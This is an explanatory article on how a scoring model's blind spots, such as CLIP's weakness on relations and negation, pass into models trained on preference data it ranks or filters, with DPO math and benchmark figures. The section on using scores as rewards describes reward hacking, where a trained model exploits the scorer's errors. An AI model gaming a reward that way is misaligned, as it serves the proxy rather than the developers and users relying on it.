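# How a scoring model's blind spots pass into models trained on the data it selects

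## What does it mean to let one model choose another model's training preferences?

Developers usually finish training a language model, or a model that answers questions about images, on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request with the better one marked. Human annotators can mark the answers, but their time is expensive and they often disagree, so many developers give the work to a second model, called the scoring model. Its scores determine which answers are marked as preferred, and sometimes which examples stay in the data. The model that learns from this data is called the trained model. If the scoring model makes a systematic mistake, the mistake is recorded in the data in the same form as a correct judgment of quality.

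For example, an image-language model writes five captions for a photograph of a dog lying on a pavement next to a skateboard. A scoring model scores how well each caption fits the photograph, and a script takes the highest-scoring caption as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. The scores below are invented but fall in the range that real models of this kind produce.

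| Caption | True of the photograph? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A dog riding a skateboard | No | 0.31 |
| A dog lying next to a skateboard | Yes | 0.30 |
| A dog and a skateboard on a pavement | Yes | 0.29 |
| A dog and a bicycle on a pavement | No | 0.26 |
| A dog resting outdoors | Yes | 0.24 |

The script pairs the caption about a riding dog with the one about a resting dog and marks the first as better. Nobody looks at the photograph again, and the model is trained on one example that ranks a false caption above a true one. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure, generating five captions per image with each captioning model and ranking them with a CLIP model.

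### How a contrastive encoder produces a score

CLIP, the best-known contrastive encoder, consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each training step, the networks process a batch of N pairs, and the program computes the similarity of every image to every text. Training adjusts the networks so that the vectors become more similar for the N real pairs and less similar for the N² − N wrong pairings. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step includes 32,768 real pairs and more than a billion wrong ones.

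In symbols, let $x_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1, and let $t$ be a learned factor that sharpens the differences. Training minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right).$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaces this comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair. Both methods assume that an image's caption is wrong for every other image in the batch. Zhai and colleagues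 call this assumption noisy.

Most of the wrong captions in the batch describe something unrelated to the dog photograph, such as a kitchen or a football match. The encoder can therefore find the right caption by detecting a dog and a skateboard, and very little in the batch forces it to distinguish lying next to a skateboard from riding one. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) attribute CLIP's errors to this kind of training, which matches whole captions to images without checking that each part of a caption is true. The errors became much rarer once they added training examples in which a single part of the caption was false, which supports their explanation.

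### What a score value means

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the image vector and the text vector. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but in *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) saw values from roughly 0 to 0.4 and never a negative one. They therefore multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread it over the range from 0 to 1. Other researchers multiply by 100. On that scale, *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean of 30.48 for COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human captions. The same cosine of 0.30 can thus appear as 0.30, 0.75 or 30 in different papers, and none of these numbers is a percentage correct.

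Over many pairs of images and text, a higher CLIP score goes with a match that people recognize. One of the clearer measurements of this comes from developmental psychology. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used video from cameras that young children wore at home. They computed the CLIP score between each utterance and the frames recorded while someone was speaking. They then asked adults to pick the original frame for an utterance from four frames, or the original utterance for a frame from four utterances. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The adults' accuracy was about that low for pairs with low CLIP scores and rose with the score, passing 50% at a score of around 0.25.

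CLIP's own accuracy on the task followed a different curve, rising steeply from close to 0% at low scores to close to 100% at high ones, with the halfway point also between 0.24 and 0.26. The human curve is more informative, because much of the steepness in CLIP's curve results from defining its "choice" as whichever option scores highest. People began to beat chance at scores where CLIP still failed, and Tan and colleagues suggest that CLIP may give some genuine matches too low a score. They also found mismatches with fairly high scores, such as "Should I get you a fork?" paired with a kitchen scene with no fork in it. Some of the highest scores came from picture books, where the page showed the words that the adult was reading aloud. CLIP also crops an image to its centre before encoding it, so an object at the edge may not affect the score at all.

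A CLIP score thus measures something like whether a caption fits an image's topic, which is enough for some comparisons but not others. When Hessel and colleagues compared a correct human caption with an incorrect one, the correct caption scored higher 99.3% of the time. When both captions were correct, the score agreed with the majority of human raters in only 56.5% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Five captions that one model writes for the same photograph tend to share a topic, so ranking them seems closer to the second comparison than the first. A test on generated artworks gave a similar result. Across images made from the same prompt, *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.4 between CLIP scores and human ratings, compared with about 0.7 between one human's ratings and another's.

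### From scores to a training signal

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ (here the photograph and the request for a caption), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the labels "preferred" and "rejected" are judgments and not ground truth, even when people supply them; a human labeller may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

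The usual way to turn pairs into mathematics is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A developer can fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r$, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. For this reason, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a reward of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next.

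Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the standard goal of earning high reward without straying far from the original model. They showed that the best model for this goal fixes the reward in turn, as $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap, which leaves a loss on the trained model itself:

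$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs and $|D|$ is the number of pairs, so the loss is an average over all of them. The quantity $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much training has raised or lowered the probability of answer $y$. The trained model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the trained model close to the reference. Each update makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks opposite to the label. At the first step, the trained and reference models are identical, so every pair has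 the same weight, whether its label is right or wrong.

This loss uses only the ranking that the CLIP scores produce, so once the script has put the riding dog above the resting dog, a gap of 0.07 has the same effect as a gap of 0.001. Some variants also use the size of the gap. *DAMA* (2025), for instance, adjusts $\beta$ according to the difference in CLIP scores, on the reasoning that a large difference marks a pair that is easy to tell apart.

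### Ranking, filtering and rewarding

Turning scores into pairs is only one of three uses, and an error behaves somewhat differently in each.

The dog example uses ranking, which is current practice well beyond CLIP. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers sampled four answers per prompt and had a judge (a generative model prompted to grade answers) score them. They labeled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. *RemoteShield* (2026) applies the same rule to an image-language model for Earth observation. Developers already correct for at least one known bias in such data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a length bias in unfiltered preference pairs, and the LLM-jp-4 team dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

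In filtering, the score decides whether an example stays. The simplest filter is a threshold. A threshold of 0.25 would remove "A dog resting outdoors" from the table, although the caption is true. A filter can also act on whole pairs. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), a study of models that both read and generate images, paired real photographs with generated ones and kept a pair only if CLIP scored the real photograph higher, which left 288 pairs from about 400 captions. A filter changes which kinds of examples the model is trained on, without writing new labels.

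The third use feeds the score to the trained model as a reward during training. Ranking and filtering work on a fixed set of outputs, which a person could in principle inspect beforehand. With a direct reward, the trained model keeps producing new outputs, and training pushes it toward whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because the scoring model is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the real goal until performance on the real goal gets worse. Because of this risk, *AR-GRPO* (2025), a method for training image generators, reduces the CLIP score to three coarse values before using it as a reward.

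### Blind spots and the routes they travel

A blind spot is a kind of difference between answers on which a scoring model errs systematically. It takes two forms.

The scoring model may not detect the difference between two answers. CLIP processes only the beginning of a long text. Radford and colleagues capped it at 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), and later papers put the limit at 77. If two long captions differ only in a fact that comes after the limit, CLIP gives both the same score. To avoid this, the *DAMA* method splits long answers into shorter pieces before CLIP scores them. When the score doesn't reflect the facts, other features of the two answers, such as wording or length, determine their order.

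The scoring model may instead favour the wrong description. Kargi and colleagues took short, correct descriptions of COCO photographs and added one plausible but false detail to each. CLIP scored the correct description higher in only 34.0% of cases, and in 27.8% when the false detail was a relation between objects. Random choice would give 50%. The riding dog in the table is an error of this sort. Random errors average out in a larger dataset, but a consistent preference for the false detail remains.

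Such errors can reach the trained model in two ways. The selected data can contain wrong labels, as when the riding dog becomes the preferred answer. It can also lack examples. If a filter keeps discarding true captions of some kind, the trained model has fewer examples of that kind to learn from, even if every remaining label is right. A trained model has inherited a scoring model's systematic error when it shows that error because of the data the scoring model selected, whether through wrong labels or missing examples.

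The remaining route is through the trained model's own image encoder. Image-language models usually contain a contrastive encoder, often a CLIP image network that developers leave frozen, as Ouali and colleagues note. Newer encoders are used in the same way, and in *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report that such models get better results with their encoder than with the original SigLIP. A trained model that contains CLIP may therefore misread the skateboard photograph just as a CLIP scoring model does, even if it learned nothing from that model's labels. Any experiment meant to show inheritance has to rule this out, for example by comparing the model before and after it trains on the selected data.

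## How does a scoring model's error become the trained model's error?

One wrong label, like the one on the riding dog, has little effect on a model that trains on thousands of pairs. The outcome depends on how often the scoring model is right about a whole type of pair, such as pairs in which one caption gives the true relation between two objects and the other a false one. Let $q$ be the share of such pairs that the scoring model labels correctly. Given $q$, the training loss determines what the trained model would end up preferring.

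### From label accuracy to the odds between two answers

Suppose the trained model treats all pairs of the type alike, so that a single number $m$ describes the reward of the right answer minus the reward of the wrong one. A share $q$ of the labels favour the right answer and the rest favour the wrong one, which makes the average Bradley-Terry loss

$$\ell(m) = -q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m).$$

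Its slope is $\sigma(m)-q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=q$, which gives a fitted reward gap of

$$m^* = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

In DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues showed, the reward gap equals $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds between the two answers, measured from the reference model. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the change in log-odds, and in terms of plain odds

$$\frac{\text{odds of the right answer after training}}{\text{odds before training}}=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

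With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10, and small differences in label accuracy become very large differences in odds.

| Label accuracy $q$ | Fitted reward gap | Change in log-odds | Odds of the right answer multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.59 | 15.9 | about 7.7 million |
| 0.59 | 0.36 | 3.6 | about 38 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | −4.1 | about 0.017 |

At $q=0.40$, a model that started with even odds between the two answers would end up about 58 times as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one. A larger $\beta$ makes this effect much smaller. At $\beta=0.5$, the same labels multiply the odds of the right answer by 0.44.

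These figures describe the optimum for a model that can set the probability of every answer freely and trains until the loss stops falling. Real training stops far short of that point. At the first step, $m$ is 0 and $\sigma(m)$ is ½, so the average push toward the right answer is proportional to $q-\tfrac12$. That is 0.33 for an accuracy of 0.83, 0.09 for 0.59 and −0.10 for 0.40. Early in training, labels that are 83% correct therefore push less than four times as hard as labels that are 59% correct, although their effects on the odds in the table differ by a factor of 200,000. The calculation is dependable only for the sign of the effect, which is the same at the first step and at the optimum.

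The trained model also may not treat all pairs of a type alike. A scoring model such as CLIP gives the same pair the same scores every time. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stress this point about any model that labels data for another. Some examples always get the wrong label, and $q$ is an average over examples. An accuracy of 0.83 can consist of 0.95 on four fifths of the pairs and 0.35 on the remaining fifth. If the trained model can tell that fifth apart, say because its captions all describe an action, it can learn the right order for most pairs and the reversed order for these.

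### Random errors and tilted errors

Random errors do not reverse the order. Suppose that, after the scoring model has labelled the pairs, an accident flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The accuracy becomes

$$q' = \tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below ½, $q'$ stays on the same side of ½ as $q$, but the training signal is weaker, so the model needs more data to learn from it. In *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), a noise-corrected version of DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as it would without noise, which is 25 times as many when 40% of labels are flipped.

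Experiments support this. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After they flipped 40% of the labels at random, ordinary DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the error rate from 5% to 50% on summarization and dialogue. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model's answers still beat the starting model's more than half the time, but with 50% wrong, they lost more often than they won.

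Gao and colleagues also compared three sources of error: random flips, mistakes that become more likely when two answers are close in quality, and a scoring model that adds independent random noise to the true reward. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, so they concluded that the harm depends on the rate of error rather than the type. But none of the three favours a particular kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't cover blind spots.

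In an invented set of caption pairs, each pair has one plain caption and one dramatic one, and the plain caption is the true one in 60% of pairs. The scoring model errs in 30% of the pairs where the plain caption is true and in 10% of those where the dramatic one is. It is right in 78% of all pairs but prefers the plain caption in only 0.7 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 46%. A model trained on these preferences that can tell plain captions from dramatic ones, but cannot check them against the photograph, learns to favor dramatic captions. If the same 22% of errors were equally likely in both kinds of pair, the scoring model would prefer the plain caption in 55.6% of pairs, and the trained model would learn to favor plain captions, which are more often true. The calculation uses the two-rate formula in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026),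 which gives each direction of error its own probability.

A much smaller tilt than this can still matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers human annotators whose working conditions change what they reward. If a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain style by 15 percentage points, labels that would have split evenly between two responses split 53 to 47. The fitted reward gap is then about 0.12, which at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of the favoured style by 3.3 at the optimum. The paper presents its values as illustrative, and nobody has measured the tilt it proposes.

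Their framework also shows why more labels do not reduce the tilt. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their labels are only as precise as those of about 48 independent people, but the tilt remains three points with or without the correlation. When one scoring model labels every pair, the whole dataset shares the same errors. Human labels can also share errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two sets of human feedback was systematic and leaned in one direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that the sign of annotators' average bias determines the direction in which a model shifts.

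*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on weaker models' labels, compares random and systematic errors most directly. In one experiment, the student was a simple classifier on top of a language model's internal features, and the teacher used only some of those features. The student could therefore reproduce every teacher error exactly, and it ended up hardly better than the teacher. When the experimenters instead used correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they randomly flipped some of a teacher's own labels, the student recovered roughly that teacher's accuracy, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

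At an accuracy of exactly one half, the formula predicts no preference, but a real network may rely on something else. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human preference data with a growing share of the labels swapped at random. At 50%, the labels held no information, but the scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. A scoring model that cannot detect a difference may therefore give the trained model a preference that nobody intended.

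### Why label smoothing cannot undo a reversal

The usual precaution against wrong labels is label smoothing, which in this setting goes by the name of conservative DPO. For each pair, it mixes the ordinary loss with a small share of the loss for the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w\succ y_l)+\varepsilon\,L(y_l\succ y_w).$$

Smoothing has the same effect on the optimum as random flips at rate $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a label accuracy of 0.40 becomes 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42. The odds of the right answer are then multiplied by 0.040 instead of 0.017, so the trained model still learns the wrong order, but less strongly. Smoothing can move the accuracy toward one half but never past it. It also weakens what the model learns where the labels are mostly right, lowering a label accuracy of 0.83 to 0.76. In the film-review experiment, smoothing scored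 0.83, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a loss that does the opposite and cancels the average effect of random flips:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w\succ y_l)-\varepsilon\,L(y_l\succ y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This correction restored the mean reward on film reviews to 0.99. With a tilted scoring model, it makes the error worse, because it moves the accuracy further from one half in whichever direction it already lies. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, an accuracy of 0.40 becomes 0.375. The method requires that fewer than half of the labels be wrong, and this condition can fail on a blind spot even when it holds for the dataset as a whole.

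Newer methods estimate whether each pair's label is wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) predicts the probability of a flip from the answers' lengths, the probabilities the model assigns them and the reward gap between them. Once the estimate passes 0.5, the update reverses direction, which a uniform correction cannot do. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the trained model's own reward gap to treat each pair as clean, flipped or tied. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) fits a weight between 0 and 1 to each pair, where 0 means a full reversal. In its experiments, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of deliberately flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

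All of this requires a way to tell which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that their likelihood does not change if someone reverses every label and swaps every weight $w$ for $1-w$. The data alone therefore cannot show which version is true, and their algorithm chooses between them by starting from an ordinary DPO fit. If a scoring model is right on only 40% of some type of pair, that first fit will probably order those pairs wrongly, and the correct labels will look flipped. Even if the true reward gap $d$ is known, the best possible test of whether a single label is flipped errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ when flipped and correct labels are equally likely. This is 27% for a gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2.

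### What taking the best and worst of several answers does

When a script pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of several candidates, the selection itself determines how the two answers differ. In a simple case, the score is the sum of a wanted property, such as accuracy, and an irrelevant one, such as a vivid style, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. *ABC-Align* (2026) similarly builds its artificial biased teacher by adding a random direction to the true reward.

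Among five candidates, the highest and lowest scores are on average 2.33 standard deviations apart. Accuracy and vividness each have a correlation of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ with the score, so the chosen and rejected answers differ on average by 2.33 × 0.71 ≈ 1.65 standard deviations on each. Training therefore favors vividness as much as accuracy. The expected difference is zero for a property that doesn't affect the score and is unrelated to the properties that do. If a desirable property has a correlation of −0.2 with the score, the chosen answers are on average 0.47 standard deviations worse on it than the rejected ones.

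With 16 candidates, the difference between chosen and rejected answers grows to 2.50 standard deviations on both properties, so generating more candidates doesn't separate the two. Counting wrong labels would not reveal the problem. Under the same assumptions, two candidates drawn at random get the wrong label on accuracy 25% of the time, while the highest- and lowest-scored of five get it only about 8% of the time. The error rate falls even though the unwanted difference between chosen and rejected answers has grown as much as the wanted one.

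Taking the extremes avoids close calls, which is an advantage. Wu swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs, either those with the smallest reward gaps or those with the largest. Swapping the small-gap pairs reversed 40% of the smaller reward model's preferences and nearly destroyed its signal, while swapping the large-gap pairs reversed 23%. Two captions that differ only in one relation will often score close together, so errors on them may do disproportionate damage.

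### When the examples are missing

If a filter removes every caption that describes how two objects relate, the remaining captions contain nothing false about relations, but no term in the loss depends on relations. How the trained model handles relations then depends on its earlier training and on whatever carries over from the remaining examples.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a clean test of this with chess puzzles. The experimenters trained models on correct solutions, but only for puzzles below a difficulty cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, often up to a rating of about 1500. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse.

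How well a trained model handles examples its teacher couldn't label depends on the trained model. Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that labels a review as positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match every label by giving weight to those two words alone, which teaches it nothing about reviews that contain neither. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of sentences can learn to judge those reviews from the same labels.

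Filtering out a category should therefore leave the trained model near its earlier ability on that category, while labels biased in one direction can make it worse than it was before training.

### When the error should not carry over

If the trained model can already reliably tell "riding" from "lying next to", it can copy the scoring model's mistakes only by treating similar photographs inconsistently. Lang and colleagues prove a version of this for a student model trained on a teacher model's labels. When wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student tends to give neighbours the same answer, it cannot copy the mistakes without also getting correctly labelled examples wrong, which raises its training loss. The proof assumes that the teacher mislabels fewer than half of the examples in each class, so it does not apply at an accuracy of 0.40.

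The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* partly bear this out. On language tasks, larger students agreed less with their teacher's errors than smaller students did, and the largest often recovered more than half of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to the subject here, students usually recovered only about 10% of that gap. When the student was much larger than its teacher, accuracy on this task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. A later paper, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), notes that such work generally assumes clean data, although real teachers often have systematic biases.

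Other training data may also correct the error. If a scoring model labels a type of pair with an accuracy of 0.40 and a second source labels it with an accuracy of 0.90, the combined labels are right half the time when the second source supplies a fifth of the pairs, and more often when it supplies more. Only pairs that differ in the relevant respect count toward that fifth, so adding good data about other matters doesn't change the calculation.

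Finally, the pairs may rarely differ in the respect that the scoring model gets wrong. Rarity would make no difference at the unconstrained optimum, because the fitted gap depends on the accuracy and not on the number of pairs, but it matters a great deal in short training. If 1% of pairs differ in a relation and the accuracy on them is 0.40, the average push toward the wrong answer is a hundredth of what it would be if all pairs differed in a relation. CLIP's weakness on relations can therefore produce many reversed labels only if the captioning model often writes one caption with a true relation and another with a false one for the same photograph.

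## Which differences between image and caption do contrastive encoders miss?

The harm a blind spot does depends on $q$, the scoring model's label accuracy for that type of pair. For contrastive encoders, the closest thing to an estimate of $q$ comes from benchmarks of compositionality, the ability to tell which property or relation belongs to which object rather than just which words and objects are present. Each test item compares a matching image and caption with a foil, a caption or image changed in one respect so that the two no longer match. The same encoder can do well on one benchmark and fail another, largely because benchmarks vary in what else differs between the right answer and the foil.

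### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of 400 sets, each with two captions and two photographs. Both captions contain the same words, as in "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". An encoder that registers only which words and objects are present cannot tell the two captions apart.

Each set produces four scores, one for every combination of caption and photograph. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

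| Caption | Photograph of a mug in grass | Photograph of grass in a mug |
|---|---|---|
| There is a mug in some grass | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| There is some grass in a mug | 0.27 | 0.32 |

A set passes on the text score if each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. This set passes, because 0.29 is above 0.27 and 0.32 is above 0.31. A set passes on the image score if each caption scores higher with its own photograph than with the other one. This set fails, because the first caption scores 0.29 with its own photograph and 0.31 with the other. The group score requires passing both, so the set fails that too.

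Random scores would pass 25% of sets on the text score and 25% on the image score, since each requires two comparisons to come out right and each comparison has a 50% chance. They would pass 16.7% on the group score, because a set passes only if its two correct image-caption pairs receive the two highest of the four scores, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings.

People reached 89.5% on the text score, 88.5% on the image score and 85.5% on the group score. A small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, reached 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%. None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested exceeded chance on the group score.

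These results are now dated, and they don't measure compositionality alone. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) went through all 400 sets and concluded that only 171 test compositionality directly. In some sets, the captions use the same words with different meanings, as when one uses the idiom "fishing for compliments". In 38 sets, the deciding detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP passed none of these on the image or group score. Others have unusual images or awkward wording, or require outside knowledge.

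CLIP still did poorly on the 171 clean sets, so problems with the other sets don't fully explain its failure. In a second test, Diwan and colleagues had CLIP search all 800 photographs for the one that matched each caption. It ranked the right photograph first for 32.9% of captions and among the first two for 54.4%, which suggests it often found the right set but picked the wrong photograph from it.

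### One image and two captions

A curator who ranks captions for a photograph has to choose between captions, not between photographs. ARO, a benchmark of attribution, relation and order with more than 50,000 cases, sets models the same task. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, built its relation and attribute parts from photographs with human annotations. In the relation part, a model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the attribute part, the wrong caption swaps the properties of two objects, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly in 63% of relation cases and 62% of attribute cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

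Some wrong captions in benchmarks can be rejected without seeing the image because they are implausible, such as one about grass eating a horse. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how well two text-only models could choose the right caption, one by rating plausibility and the other by rating grammar. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and similar benchmarks, a text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison. A high score on those tasks is therefore little evidence that a model uses the image.

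Their replacement, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 pairs. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible foils for COCO captions, and the researchers discarded any foil that was true of the photograph. They then balanced the remaining pairs so that the foil was more plausible or more grammatical than the correct caption as often as the reverse, and by the same amounts. The text-only models' scores fell to between 49% and 50%.

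SugarCrepe's results are the nearest published figures to $q$ for a curator's comparison, although they date from 2023.

| Change made to the caption | CLIP ViT-B/32 (%) | Best of 17 CLIP models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object replaced | 90.9 | 96.9 | 100 |
| An attribute replaced | 80.1 | 88.1 | 99 |
| A relation replaced | 69.2 | 74.8 | 97 |
| Two objects swapped | 61.4 | 67.5 | 99 |
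| Two attributes swapped | 64.0 | 74.9 | 100 |
| An object added | 77.2 | 93.1 | 99 |
| An attribute added | 68.8 | 86.1 | 99 |

Every figure is above 50%, so labels of this quality would on average move a trained model in the right direction, though only weakly for relations and swaps. Larger encoders closed most of the gap on replaced and added objects but much less of it on swaps.

The rows for additions conflict with the 34% that Kargi and colleagues measured for added false details, probably because the starting texts differ. Their descriptions were short, and a plausible addition may make a short description more like the full captions in CLIP's training data, whereas SugarCrepe's additions lengthen captions that were already complete. If so, CLIP's accuracy on added false details and a curator's value of $q$ both depend on the kind of captions being ranked.

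### Statements about what is absent

Negation produces the most lopsided results. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In its multiple-choice part, a model picks the true description of an image from four options. On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true description said an object was present, but only 3% of the time when it said one was absent, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

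The word "not" has little effect on CLIP's scores. Given a photograph of a dog, CLIP tends to choose "this image does not include a dog" over "this image does not include a bicycle", because only the first caption mentions something in the photograph. CLIP would usually mislabel a pair of captions like these.

Replacing CLIP's small architecture with one about seven times its size did not improve results, and neither did using SigLIP. Two encoders built for medical images scored 15.8 and 33.2 percentage points lower when a question about an image used negation.

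Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the encoders' trouble with negation to their training data, in which captions rarely say what is missing from an image. For the same reason, the blind spot does limited damage when a scoring model ranks ordinary captions. It can do more damage when the model ranks answers to questions, where "no, there is no bicycle" is a normal thing to write.

### Single edits to one scene

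Contrastive encoders do worst on the most controlled test so far, *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026). In earlier benchmarks with two images per item, the images typically differed in about 97% of their pixels, so an encoder could match captions to images using differences unrelated to the tested property. To avoid this, Delisle and Perona generated 80 realistic scenes and edited each one about 22 times, making a single change each time that altered 8% of the pixels on average. One of the two researchers inspected every edited image and discarded 22.4%, and a later audit of 300 pairs found two with an unintended change.

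The resulting benchmark has 1,776 items, each with two images and two captions, and is scored in the same way as Winoground. All 22 encoders tested had group scores below the chance level of 16.7%. The best, a large SigLIP 2 model, scored 13.9%, and CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 4.4%. The same SigLIP 2 model scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an older benchmark in which each item's two images show different scenes. It scored 15.2% on Winoground, which is still below chance after four years of new encoders.

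The table gives group scores for some of the sixteen kinds of edit. DreamLIP is an encoder trained on long, detailed captions.

| Edit | CLIP ViT-B/32 (%) | SigLIP 2, large (%) | DreamLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour changed | 20.4 | 36.2 | 52.4 |
| Two colours swapped | 2.2 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| One material changed | 1.7 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Two materials swapped | 0.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| An object replaced | 5.9 | 29.7 | 8.3 |
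| An action changed | 7.9 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| The number of objects changed | 1.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| An object removed | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| An object moved | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Two objects' positions swapped | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

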